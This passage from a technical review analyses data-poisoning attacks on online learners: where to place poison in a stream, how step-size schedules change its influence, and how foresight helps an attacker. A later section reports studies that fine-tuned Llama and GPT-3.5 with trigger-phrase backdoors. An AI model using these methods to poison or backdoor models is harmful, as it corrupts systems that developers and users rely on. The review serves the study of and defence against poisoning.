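Wang and Chaudhuri tested the three searches on streams of 400 examples from four datasets. One was synthetic, with two features drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, and another was Spambase, a collection of emails. The other two contained images, with handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST in one and sandals and boots from Fashion-MNIST in the other. To save computation, the researchers reduced each image to 50 features by random projection. They ran every attack in both the semi-online and the fully online setting, against learners with constant, slow-decay and fast-decay step sizes, and averaged the results over eight runs.

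Wang and Chaudhuri compared the searches with two baselines. Offline is Biggio and colleagues' method with random positions. Label-flip keeps the features of K clean examples and reverses their labels. For Label-flip, they tried flipping the first K examples, the last K and a random selection, and reported whichever worked best, which favors the baseline.

Label flipping and the offline method both did less damage than the best of the three searches. Overall, the Incremental and Interval attacks were the most effective in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective in the fully online setting. Wang and Chaudhuri show the accuracies only as curves, so these rankings are more reliable than any figures read off the plots.

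The success of Teach-and-Reinforce is also evidence that the Incremental search gets stuck in local optima, which is how Wang and Chaudhuri explain its weaker results. The Incremental attack may use any K positions, including all those that Teach-and-Reinforce tries, so with a perfect search it would do at least as well on the attacker's goal. A tester who ran only the Incremental attack in the fully online setting would underestimate the danger.

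All three searches did more damage under fast decay than under the other two schedules. They chose different parts of the stream depending on the schedule and the setting. The semi-online setting appeared easier to attack than the fully online one, as expected, since the average error over a series of models can never exceed the error of the worst one.

The attacks were much weaker on the two-feature Gaussian data, even though the budgets there went up to at least 160 of the 400 examples. Wang and Chaudhuri do not explain why. One likely reason is that the feasible set is smaller with fewer features. One poison point can move the weights by at most ηₜ√d, which is 1.4 times the step size with two features but 7.1 times with 50. The weak results may therefore be due more to the low dimension of the data than to the searches, and an attack that fails on a two-dimensional example may still work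 on real data.

It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage over label flipping came from the search itself. A flipped example keeps its ordinary feature values, while gradient ascent can push every feature towards the edge of the box, where examples move the model further. The 2018 tests include no baseline that uses extreme feature values without a search.

A later comparison partly fills this gap. Wang and colleagues placed all the poison at the end of the stream and tested the 2018 gradient method against two attacks that aim at a target model, the reverse of the one the learner would have reached on clean data. One, called Simplistic, uses examples that point straight from the current weights towards the target. It adapts their size so that the weights do not overshoot, which normally means smaller examples as the target gets closer, and it never exceeds the filter's limit. The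 other is a greedy attack that selects whichever permitted example brings the next model closest to the target. On four datasets with between 9 and 784 features, all three were effective, but the gradient method usually did best. The greedy attack may also use the largest examples that the filter permits, so the gradient method's advantage over it cannot come only from using large examples. (The researchers scored the attacks mainly by how closely the final weights pointed in the target's direction, which is a different measure from the accuracy used in 2018.)

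### How far the searches may fall short

Even the best of these attacks gives only a lower bound on the damage the worst stream could do. To know how much more damage is possible, a tester would need an exact solution or an upper bound, and both are hard to get.

Work on fixed datasets suggests that choosing which examples to corrupt is difficult even when the learner does not update step by step. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who flips training labels so that a linear classifier can fit all the resulting labels and still give one chosen test point the label the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof turns a network into a dataset in which finding the fewest flips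 amounts to finding the fewest nodes that touch every link, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

This theorem does not apply directly to online gradient descent. Gupta and colleagues' attacker can rely on any linear classifier that fits the labels, whereas the update rule and the order of the stream determine which model an online learner produces. But the theorem makes it less likely that anyone will find a fast exact method for choosing positions.

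*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the online problem. It expresses the attacker's choices, every training update and the final test as one large set of equations and inequalities, and passes them to a general-purpose solver. As in Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online setting, the attacker knows the starting weights and the order of the data, and every poisoned example keeps its position. The main differences are that the learner may process examples in batches and make several passes over them, and that classification uses the hinge loss, which is easier to express in this form than the logistic loss.

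The solver keeps track of the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack can cause, and it tries to close the gap between them. If the attack's damage equals the limit, no attack can be more damaging. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still valid, though it may be loose.

In a test with 100 training points, Sosnin and colleagues could prove optimality within an hour only for attacks that flipped five labels or fewer. There are already 75 million ways to choose five of 100 points. The loss function also affects the difficulty. On a medical dataset with 320 training points, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, they found the optimal way to alter 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. That test used squared error, which is simpler for the solver because it needs no yes-or-no variables. The attacker aimed to maximise the training loss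 summed over the whole run, which resembles the fully online objective.

An exact solver cannot yet replace gradient search on a stream of realistic length, but it can help test the search on a shorter one. A tester could shorten the stream until the solver can find the worst attack, run the Incremental or Interval search on the same stream, and measure how much less damage the search's attack does. Gradient search can also help the solver, since Sosnin and colleagues point out that any existing attack can be used as a starting solution.

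Researchers still use gradients for larger problems. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which concerns models trained on fixed data, calls its version of the problem strongly NP-hard and then uses projected gradient ascent, the same basic method as in 2018. For neural networks, however, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradients through ordinary training were often infinite and gave little guidance even when finite. A linear model trained with small steps avoids infinite gradients because each backward step shrinks the gradient instead of magnifying it.

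Engstrom and colleagues made the gradients useful by changing the network and its training, for example by scaling down the final outputs. They then reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier from 92% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%). The same altered images reduced the accuracy of an unmodified network from 92.8% to 82.6%. The network made 12 passes over shuffled data, so the attack did not depend on the order of a stream.

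Under the same limits on pixel values, the strongest earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Anyone judging the classifier by that attack would have concluded that poisoning 2.5% of its data was almost harmless.

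## Working out whether early or late poison does more damage

The 2018 searches poisoned the end of the stream under some step-size schedules and the start under others. A short formula accounts for most of this pattern. It also shows that whether early or late poison does more damage depends on both the starting step size and how fast the steps decay. Wang and Chaudhuri did not publish this analysis. The derivation and figures below are new calculations from their constants: a stream of 400 examples, λ = 0.4 and a starting step size η₀. On three of their four datasets, η₀ is 0.005 for constant steps and 0.1 for both kinds of decay.

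### From one poison point to the final model

A poison point at position i first changes the weights by an amount proportional to the step size ηᵢ. (Positions count from 1 here, as in the earlier table of step sizes.) Each later update then shrinks that change, as in the backward pass of the 2018 searches. For each unit by which the weights have moved, the gradient of the regulariser changes by λ and the gradient of the loss by about h, the curvature of the loss. The update at position s therefore leaves a fraction 1 − ηₛ(λ + h) of the change, which gives

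influence of position i ≈ ηᵢ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁(λ + h)) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂(λ + h)) × … × (1 − η_T(λ + h))

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) published the full version of this formula in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. They wanted to find harmful training examples without retraining the model once for each example. In their version, the curvature is a matrix that changes at every step, and the product ends with the gradient of the example in question. Replacing the matrices with a single number h makes the schedules easy to compare but loses some accuracy.

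For the logistic loss, the curvature h in a given direction is the average of p(1 − p) times the squared length of the example along that direction, where p is the fraction from the update rule. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, the average of h over all directions is at most 0.25 when every feature lies between −1 and 1. In a single direction, h can reach 12.5 with 50 features. To cause errors, an attacker has to move the model in directions that separate the two classes. Clean examples probably vary more than average along those directions, so h there may well be above average.

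The formula leaves out how badly the current model fits the poison point. The learner multiplies each example by p, which falls as the model's prediction moves towards the label. If y w·x is −3, p is 0.953. Once the poison has raised y w·x to +3, p is 0.047, so the same poison point changes the model only one-twentieth as much. Each point in a run of similar poison points therefore has less effect than the one before. Clean examples in between move the model back and make the next poison point effective again, which is a reason to spread poison out even when the formula predicts more damage from poison at one end of the stream.

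### What the three schedules do

The table below compares the first and last positions, and the first and last blocks of 40, since an attacker usually has more than one poison point. Each combined figure is the sum of the block's 40 influences, which is how far the final weights would move if all 40 points pushed them in the same direction, each with a gradient of length 1.

| Schedule | h | First point's influence divided by last point's | First 40 points combined | Last 40 points combined |
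|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.45 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| Slow decay | 0 | 4.4 | 0.306 | 0.197 |
| Fast decay | 0 | 228 | 0.703 | 0.026 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.175 |
| Slow decay | 1 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.179 |
| Fast decay | 1 | 55 | 0.257 | 0.026 |

With constant steps, late poison always has more influence on the final model, because every point gets the same step and the influence of earlier points has more time to fade. On Spambase, where the constant step was 0.01, the first point would have only 20% of the last point's influence if h = 0, when only the regulariser reduces the influence of earlier points.

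When the step size decays slowly, a poisoned point's position hardly matters for most of the stream. The first step is 20 times as large as the last, but with h = 0 the regulariser reduces the first point's influence to 4.4 times that of the last. Only about the first 50 examples have more influence than the last one. Influence then falls to a minimum of 88% of the last point's near position 156 before rising again.

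A little curvature is enough to make late poison more damaging. The first and last points have equal influence when h is about 0.39. This threshold falls to about 0.14 for blocks of 40 points and 0.09 for blocks of 80, because the very large steps at the start apply to only a few points. A tester who compared only the first and last points would therefore expect early poison to do more damage in many cases where, with a realistic budget, late poison does more.

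Under fast decay, early points have far more influence, but this is partly due to the choice of η₀. Moving one position later, from i to i + 1, multiplies the influence by exactly

i / (i + 1 − a), where a = η₀(λ + h)/λ

When a is below 1, influence falls along the stream, so early poison does more damage. When a is above 1, influence rises and late poison does more damage. When a equals 1, every position has the same influence. With η₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, a is 0.1 + 0.25h, so late poison does more damage only if h exceeds 3.6. On Spambase, where η₀ was 0.2 for fast decay, the threshold for h is 1.6.

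If η₀ is raised to 1 with the same 1/t shape and h = 0, then a equals 1 and early poison loses its advantage completely. The combined influence of the first 40 points falls from 0.703 to 0.25. Their steps are ten times as large, but the later steps are larger too and erase more of their effect. The combined influence of the last 40 points rises from 0.026 to 0.25. At this η₀, any positive curvature gives late points more influence than early ones. Two testers could therefore both describe their learner as having "1/t decay" and get opposite results about whether early or late poison does more damage.

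### When every model counts

In the fully online setting, a poison point harms every model from its own position onwards, so the attacker should add up its influence on all of them. With a constant step η, a point that affects n models has a total influence of

(1 − (1 − η(λ + h))ⁿ) / (λ + h)

The first point affects all 400 models, while the last affects only one. With h = 0, the first point's total is 1.38 and the last point's is 0.005, a ratio of about 276. Under the same constant steps, the first point had less than half the last point's influence on the final model. Curvature reduces the advantage of early poison but does not reverse it, since the ratio is still 134 when h = 1.

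Comparing the two extremes exaggerates how much an attacker loses by waiting. A point at position 200 still does 60% of the first point's total damage with h = 0, and 80% with h = 1. Higher curvature makes each point's effect fade sooner, so a point in the middle of the stream does most of its damage before the stream ends. Since consecutive poison points also have diminishing returns, an attacker may lose little or nothing by spreading some of the budget over the stream.

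A decaying step size increases the advantage of poisoning early. With η₀ = 1 under fast decay, all positions matter equally to the final model, but early points still do more damage in the fully online setting because they affect more models.

### The positions that the 2018 searches chose

Wang and Chaudhuri recorded where each of their attacks put its poison. For Teach-and-Reinforce, the table gives the share of the budget that the attack most often used on the first examples. A share of 0 means the attack spread its poison evenly, which is the closest it can get to poisoning the end.

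| Schedule | Setting | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-Reinforce, share at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Semi-online | End | End | 0 |
| Slow decay | Semi-online | End | End | 0 |
| Fast decay | Semi-online | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Constant | Fully online | Start, but more spread out on images | Start | 0.25 on images, 0.75 on the other datasets |
| Slow decay | Fully online | Start, but more spread out on images | Start | 0 on images, 0.75 on the other datasets |
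| Fast decay | Fully online | Start | Start | 0.75 |

The formula matches the semi-online rows for constant steps and fast decay unless the curvature h is very high. For a budget of 40, it matches the slow-decay row only if h is above about 0.14. That is plausible because h can average as much as 0.25 across directions and is probably higher in the directions that matter, but Wang and Chaudhuri did not report it.

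The formula also fits the fully online setting, where the attacks concentrate at the start of the stream. It does not explain why they spread out more on the two image datasets than on Spambase and the Gaussian data. Faster erasure or faster diminishing returns on images could cause this.

The possible error in the gradient code is unlikely to explain these choices, because the Interval attack, which chooses its window by the actual result, also chose the end under slow decay. The error could still have affected the Incremental attack, which selects examples by their gradients. An extra λ in the shrink factor has the same effect on the search as raising h by 0.4. Under slow decay with h = 0, this would lower the first point's apparent influence from 4.4 times the last point's to about the same, which could push the Incremental attack towards the end.

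The position labels are coarse, though. Wang and Chaudhuri divided the stream into 20 equal parts, plotted how often each part contained poison, and summarised the plots as "Start", "End" or "Uniform". For the Interval attack on the Gaussian data they used a budget of 160, so one window covers 40% of the stream. The table supports a claim about which end of the stream an attacker should prefer, but gives little evidence about the best position within it.

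### Where the formula breaks down

The formula applies to small changes in the model, but a successful attack moves the model a long way. Take a clean example that the model classifies correctly with a score of 3. Its p(1 − p) is 0.045, so it seems to resist small changes only weakly. If the attack reverses the score to −3, the magnitude of the example's gradient grows from 0.047 to 0.953 times the length of its feature vector. The average curvature between the two scores is 0.151 times the squared length of that vector, more than three times the curvature at the clean model. Measuring h at the clean model may therefore underestimate how fast clean examples repair the damage and overestimate the damage that early poison does.

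Using a single h also ignores large differences between directions. In a word filter, a clean message can change only the weights of the words it contains. Later messages soon correct a poisoned weight for a common word. If a word never appears in clean messages, h is zero for that word, and only the regulariser reduces its weight. Goodman and Yih's filter has no regulariser, so the poisoned weight would remain indefinitely. Early poison therefore lasts much longer if it targets rare features, whatever the schedule.

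Moving the model further does not always cause more errors. A shift causes no errors if every example stays on the right side of the boundary, and once the model misclassifies every example, a larger shift cannot add more. In the fully online setting, an attacker may therefore do more damage with a moderate shift that lasts than with a large one that fades.

Hara and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the full matrix formula for strongly convex losses, which include the regularised logistic loss. The proof requires every step size to be at most 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest possible curvature including the regulariser. With 50 features in the 2018 box, Λ can be as high as 12.9, so the step size must stay below 0.078. Constant steps of 0.005 are well below this, but slow decay exceeds it at the first update and fast decay at the first three, which are the updates that matter most for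 early poison.

Even where the condition holds, the limit on the error is always larger than the influence that the formula estimates, so it rules out very large errors but cannot confirm that poison does more damage at one position than at another. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Hara and colleagues' limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of updates.

A tester can measure the actual effect without the formula by running the same attack on the first K positions, the last K and an even spread. This takes three searches, one to optimise the poison points for each placement. The formula is most useful for deciding which schedules and starting step sizes to test this way, and for noticing when a search has chosen an implausible part of the stream.

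### Whether fast decay is the most vulnerable schedule

Wang and Chaudhuri conjectured that their attacks did the most damage under fast decay because the classifier then depends heavily on a few initial points. They suggested averaging recent models as a remedy.

The step sizes support the conjecture. With their constants, the first 40 examples account for 65% of the total step size under fast decay, 29% under slow decay and 10% under constant steps. In the influence table, the best block of 40 under fast decay with h = 0 has a combined influence of 0.703, which is 2.3 times that of the best block under slow decay and 3.7 times that of the best under constant steps. The gap narrows as curvature rises, and fast decay loses its lead over constant steps at an h of about 1.4.

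But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule's shape, because the starting step sizes also differed. A range of starting step sizes could have met the requirement of more than 90% accuracy on a clean stream. If the constant step size had been 0.02 instead of 0.005, the last 40 points would have had a combined influence of 0.687 with h = 0, almost the same as the first 40 under fast decay. If η₀ had been 1 under fast decay, no block of 40 points would have had a combined influence above 0.25. A fairer test would tune each schedule to the same clean accuracy or, better, plot damage against clean accuracy for several starting step sizes per schedule.

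The danger under fast decay also depends on the attacker being present at the very beginning. Someone who gains access halfway through the stream can get a combined influence of at most 0.043 from 40 consecutive points with h = 0, compared with 0.192 under constant steps. Against such an attacker, fast decay is the safest of the three schedules. The 2018 tests could not show this because their clairvoyant attacker could alter any example, including the earliest ones. The comparison changes again if an operator restarts the schedule whenever the learner is retrained, since each restart brings back the large early steps.

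The claim therefore holds for the learners that Wang and Chaudhuri tested, when the attacker can poison the start of the stream. This does not show that 1/t decay is the most vulnerable step-size schedule in general. Wang and colleagues used a constant step size in their follow-up, so their results do not test the ranking either.

### Position and step size in language-model poisoning

More recent evidence about the position of poison comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger phrase followed the request. They trained for one pass over the data, in batches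 of 32 with a constant step size of 0.00005. They either mixed the poison throughout the data or concentrated it at the beginning or the end.

Spreading the poison evenly worked best. Poison at the end was about as effective with at least 100 poisoned examples. Twenty could implant the backdoor at the beginning but not at the end, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the harmless fine-tuning data somehow makes the model harder to poison later. In support of this, poisoning at the end took fewer poison points after 1,000 examples than after 10,000. In the influence formula, the response to a poison point depends only on the current step size and misfit, so the formula has no term for such an effect.

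The evidence on early poison is somewhat inconsistent. Souly and colleagues wrote that clean fine-tuning does not completely remove a backdoor learned from 20 early examples, but they also described poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective when they compared positions. The length of the clean training that follows clearly matters, because the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples had come before.

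They then repeated the comparison with a step size that fell linearly from the same starting value. Evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, and poison at the beginning remained mostly ineffective. Poison at the end became much less successful, which they attributed to the small final steps.

The formula gives a similar pattern for a linear schedule. Suppose the 2018 learner's step size fell linearly from 0.01 to nearly zero over 400 examples. The most influential position would be around 84 with h = 0 and around 231 with h = 1. The last points would have almost no influence because their steps are tiny, and the first would lose influence as later updates erased their effect. The best place for poison may therefore be in the middle of the stream rather than at either end.

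Souly and colleagues also varied the step size. Llama needed more poisoned examples when the constant step was smaller. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 1,000 training examples and the poison spread evenly, cutting the step-size multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% from 20 to 90. If each poisoned example's effect were proportional to its step, the cut would have required 16 times as many examples, not 4.5 times. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method and a success rate need not rise in proportion to the change in the weights.

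Another experiment came closer to separating the immediate effect of poison from its later erasure. The researchers took three published checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. They trained each on up to 10 fully poisoned batches with the same small step size. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. With the original, larger step sizes, they needed roughly the same number of batches, although results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier. When the researchers then continued training the latest checkpoint on clean data, the backdoor weakened only slowly.

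These results do not carry over directly to attacks on overall accuracy. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean examples do little to correct the model's response to it, just as clean email does not correct the weight of a word it never contains. An attack on accuracy changes predictions that are constantly tested against clean examples, so early poison of that kind would probably fade faster than an early backdoor.

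### Evidence from the placement of useful data

Like an attacker deciding when to insert poison, developers of language models want to place a limited amount of especially valuable data at the point in training where it most affects the final model. Several recent studies of this question test parts of the influence formula at a much larger scale, though none involves poison.

*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) derives the same product for AdamW, the optimiser that most language-model developers use. AdamW rescales its gradients and shrinks the weights a little at each step. An update's share of the final weights is proportional to its step size times all the later shrink factors. The formula has no curvature term, which corresponds to h = 0. Bergsma and colleagues note that old updates fade exponentially under a constant step size, while decaying the step size evens out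 the contributions.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) tested the formula without curvature on finished models with between 111 million and 3.9 billion parameters. The researchers computed each model's loss on every batch of its training data, in the order the model had seen them. A low loss suggests that the model retained that batch well. The formula overstated how much the models retained from early batches. To match the measurements, the researchers had to multiply it by a factor that gives early data less weight, on the grounds that the loss surface shifts as training continues. A tester who sets h = 0 for convenience may likewise overstate the effect of early poison.

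They also trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model, placing the same code data in a different tenth of each run. When the step size dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the data was just before the drop, not at the end. The formula gives the same answer for the 2018 learner. If its constant step of 0.005 fell to 1% of that value after position 280, the last example before the drop would have about 100 times the influence of the last example in the stream.

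The misfit factor shows up in Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They applied Hara and colleagues' formula to Pythia-410M and divided out the step size, so the scores reflect only the size of the gradients and the later erasure. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start, low for a long stretch and then gradually higher towards the end. They attributed the early peak to the large gradients of an untrained model, and the later rise to the fact that late examples have fewer similar examples after them. The 2018 learner started from a trained classifier, so clean data would not produce such a peak. A learner that starts with all weights at zero may be more exposed early on. (The calculation treats the model as if plain gradient descent had trained it, although it used a variant of Adam.)

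*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows most clearly that the step-size schedule can reverse the best position for data in training. Its main experiments continued the training of a 630-million-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical text. With a constant step size, putting all the mathematical text at the end gave the lowest final loss on that text. With a step size that decayed throughout, introducing the text earlier and mixing it with general data worked better. The same reversal occurred in a larger model of a different design.

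However, the paper's theoretical model produces this reversal for a different reason than the 2018 learner does. In the paper's model, late placement works better under constant steps because an uninterrupted final stretch of mathematical text best suppresses the random noise in earlier updates. General data does not erase what the mathematical text has taught. The experiments therefore support testing position and schedule together, but they are not evidence that late poison is stronger because clean examples erase the effect of earlier poison.

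## Allowing for an attacker who cannot see future data

The 2018 tests used a clairvoyant attacker, so they may overstate the danger from attackers who see only past data. Two studies have compared attackers with and without foresight, and their results for greedy attacks seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that a greedy attack did little better than no attack, while Margiotta and colleagues found that one came close to the clairvoyant attack. Most of the conflict comes from how much weight each greedy attack gives to the next model.

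### An attacker who pays for each change

Margiotta and colleagues use a teacher-student model, a common simplification in which a teacher model supplies the clean labels and a student model learns from them. In the simplest version, the student is a linear model that learns by online gradient descent on the squared difference between its score and the label. The labels are therefore numbers, and their signs give the classes.

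The attacker wants the student to copy a target model. If the clean label is y and the target model's label is y\*, the student receives

(1 − a) y + a y\*

The attacker chooses the action a. At a = 0 the label stays clean, at a = 1 it becomes the target label, and above 1 it overshoots the target. The attacker has no budget K and may alter every label, but larger changes carry a larger penalty. The attacker's total penalty at each step is half the average squared gap between the student's scores and the target labels, plus ½Ca², measured in units of the average squared gap between clean and target labels. A higher C penalizes changes more heavily, so Margiotta and colleagues call 1/C the attack strength.

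Suppose the student learns from very large batches and the attacker keeps a constant. The student ends up fitting the labels it receives, so it moves a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target. The long-run cost per step is then

½(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

which is lowest at a = 1/(C + 1). Margiotta and colleagues reach the same result with optimal control theory, which also lets the attacker vary a over time. The student therefore moves 20% of the way to the target when C = 4, halfway when C = 1 and 80% of the way when C = 0.25.

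### Why accuracy collapses at C = 1

If the attacker wants every prediction reversed, the target label is −y and the student receives (1 − 2a)y. At C = 1.1, the labels shrink to about 5% of their clean size but keep the right sign, and the student still classifies everything correctly. At C = 0.9 they are about 5% of their clean size with the wrong sign, and the student gets everything wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero as C falls below 1, although the weights have hardly moved. (The paper's printed formula has this step the wrong way round, with full accuracy under strong attacks, but the surrounding text describes the collapse correctly.)

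Someone monitoring only accuracy would get no warning before the collapse, but someone monitoring the scores would see them shrink much earlier. The jump depends on the target being an exact reversal of the teacher. If the target's weights were at right angles to the teacher's and equally large, the student at C = 1 would misclassify 25% of examples with normally distributed features, and the error would rise smoothly as C fell.

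The threshold is less alarming than it may seem, because the attacker alters every label. Flipping a random half of the labels would have the same average effect as a = 0.5, so the collapse at C = 1 corresponds to the familiar fact that a learner cannot do better than chance when half its labels are wrong.

Margiotta and colleagues also studied an attacker who can change only a fraction ρ of each batch. For large batches, the student moves 1/(C/ρ + 1) of the way to the target, as if C were 1/ρ times as large. At C = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this is 9%. To move the student halfway by changing a tenth of the labels, the attacker would need a = 5, which makes each changed label nine times its clean size with the opposite sign. A filter that kept a at 1 or below would limit the student to 10% of the way.

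### Why small batches are easier to attack

With finite batches, the attacker can exploit differences between examples. In Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attack, the attacker observes the current batch and model, then picks the action that minimises the cost of the change plus a weighted cost of the next model. They apply one action to the whole batch.

Let v be the squared gap between an example's clean and target labels, divided by its average. The same action moves the student further when v is large. If the student is already a fraction r of the way to the target, the greedy action for small steps is approximately

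a = (1 − r) v̄ / C

where v̄ is the average of v over the batch. The student stops drifting when the average of (a − r)v̄ is zero. For normally distributed features, v̄ has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 2/P, where P is the batch size. Substituting the action gives

r = 1 / ((P/(P + 2))C + 1)

| Batch size P | Fraction of the way to the target at C = 1 | Average action at C = 1 | C at which the average student is halfway |
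|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

When the student updates on one example at a time, the attacker moves it further than with large batches, using half the average action. Large batches average away the differences between examples, so the attacker can no longer concentrate large changes on the examples where they have the most effect. The critical attack strength is therefore about a third as high for single-example updates as for very large batches. Around that point, the single-example student's accuracy falls gradually rather than abruptly because its weights fluctuate from step to step.

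Large batches are no defence against an attacker who can choose a separate action for each label. The student then moves 1/(C/3 + 1) of the way, or 0.75 at C = 1, whatever the batch size. The factor of 3 comes from the normal distribution of the features, and features with more extreme values would help the attacker more.

### The tests on images

Margiotta and colleagues ran the greedy attack on two image tasks. To classify MNIST 1s and 7s, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and a logistic regression on 10 features, and updated all weights during the attack. For CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, they used two larger networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, and updated only the last layer. A separately trained network of the same design supplied the clean labels as graded scores.

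They limited a to between 0 and 1. They averaged the last 1,000 steps of ten streams of 100,000 batches each, except for LeNet, for which they report single runs. Accuracy collapsed past a critical attack strength in all four models, and models trained on smaller batches were more vulnerable. The logistic regression's accuracy collapsed at a strength of about 1, when the student was roughly halfway to the target. The other results are shown only as curves.

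The agreement with the linear theory is less surprising than the choice of networks suggests. The last layer of each network had 10 inputs and one output, and the features in VGG11 and ResNet18 were fixed, so the attack on those two acted on a learner with about ten weights. Only LeNet tests the theory on a network in which every layer changes. The experiments also include no clairvoyant attack, so they do not measure how much seeing future data helps an attacker.

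That comparison comes from the synthetic data. With C = 1, single-example batches and 10 features, the clairvoyant attack had the lowest running cost for both the linear model and a similar model with a nonlinear output. The greedy attack's running cost was slightly higher, and the best constant action had the highest. For a two-layer network, the clairvoyant problem was too hard to solve, so the greedy attack could be compared only with a constant action and with reinforcement learning that observed just the last layer.

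### Why the greedy attack failed in the earlier study

Zhang and colleagues' clearest example uses a clustering learner rather than a classifier. The learner tracks the centres of two groups of points on a line. The true centres are at −1 and +1, the learner starts with estimates of −2 and +2, and the attacker wants to move the estimates to −3 and +3. The attacker can move every point as it arrives. The penalty at each step is the squared size of the move plus 10 times the squared distance of the estimated centres from their targets. The table gives the discounted total of these penalties over 500 steps.

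| Attack | Total cost | Share of the clairvoyant attack's saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3372 | 11% |
| Planned by reinforcement learning | 1267 | 99.5% |
| Planned by model predictive control | 1265 | 99.6% |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 | 100% |

The experiments also covered five datasets with this kind of learner and five with online logistic regression. On all ten, the greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant attack on the seven datasets where it looked 80 steps ahead. On the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and it performed between the greedy and optimal attacks.

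A simplified version with one centre shows why the greedy attack did poorly. Suppose the clean points average −1, the target is −3 and the step size is 0.01. Moving a point by 1 moves the centre by only 0.01 in the next model. An attacker who counts that model once should move each point by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 times the remaining distance to the target. The centre then settles at −1.18, close to the −1 it would reach without an attack.

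But 99% of each shift remains after the next update, 98% after the one after that, and so on. Even with later effects discounted by 1% per step, the total effect is about 50 times the immediate one. An attacker who still looks only one step ahead, but gives the next model a weight of 50, moves each point by five times the remaining distance, and the centre settles at −2.67.

Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attack includes such a weight, and calibrating it makes up for much of the planning that the attack lacks. For the linear model, they set the weight to the number of features divided by the step size, which was 50 in their main synthetic tests. For other models, the attacker calibrates it by simulating the learner on past data. With a weight of 1 instead of 50, every change would in effect be penalized 50 times as heavily, and the student in the single-example case at C = 1 would move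 only about 6% of the way to the target instead of 75%.

The five logistic-regression results are even weaker evidence against greedy attacks. The cost function that Zhang and colleagues print for that learner evaluates the current model, which a change to the current example cannot affect. Under this formula, the best greedy action is to leave every example clean. Their code may have scored the next model instead, but the greedy results are nearly equal to those with no attack, as the printed formula predicts.

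The two studies also measured attacks over different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues started from a random model and measured the first 300 steps on the real datasets, so reaching the target quickly mattered. In the logistic-regression tests, the planned attacks made such large early changes that their running total cost rose above that of no attack in the first 50 steps, then fell much faster. Margiotta and colleagues measured long-run results and had tuned their weight for them. A fixed weight might do worse over a short attack, and neither study tried the calibrated greedy attack on Zhang and colleagues' tasks.

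### How much foresight is worth

Both studies suggest that seeing future data helps an attacker little if the attacker uses past data well. In the clustering example, it accounts for less than 1% of the possible saving. This is probably because small steps average over many examples. The attacker needs to know what kind of data will arrive, which it can learn from past data, but hardly needs to know the exact examples.

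One can show this directly for Margiotta and colleagues' linear model, though the paper does not. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, among all sequences of actions with the same total perturbation cost, including those chosen with knowledge of the whole stream, the ones proportional to v move the average student furthest. The calibrated greedy attack on single examples uses such actions, so a clairvoyant attacker has no long-run advantage over it when steps are very small.

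Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on how much worse an attacker does by estimating the data distribution instead of knowing it. The bound does not explain their results, because it does not compare the attacker with one who knows the actual stream and because it is very loose. With their discount factor of 0.99, it is useful only if the estimated distribution is within about 0.01 of the true one, on a scale where 2 means no overlap.

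Neither result necessarily applies to the 2018 attacks. Both studies drew examples independently from a fixed distribution and let the attacker alter every one. If the data drift or arrive in bursts, past examples are a worse guide to future ones. An attacker who is limited to K poison points and cannot see future data must also decide whether to use a point now or wait for a better opportunity.

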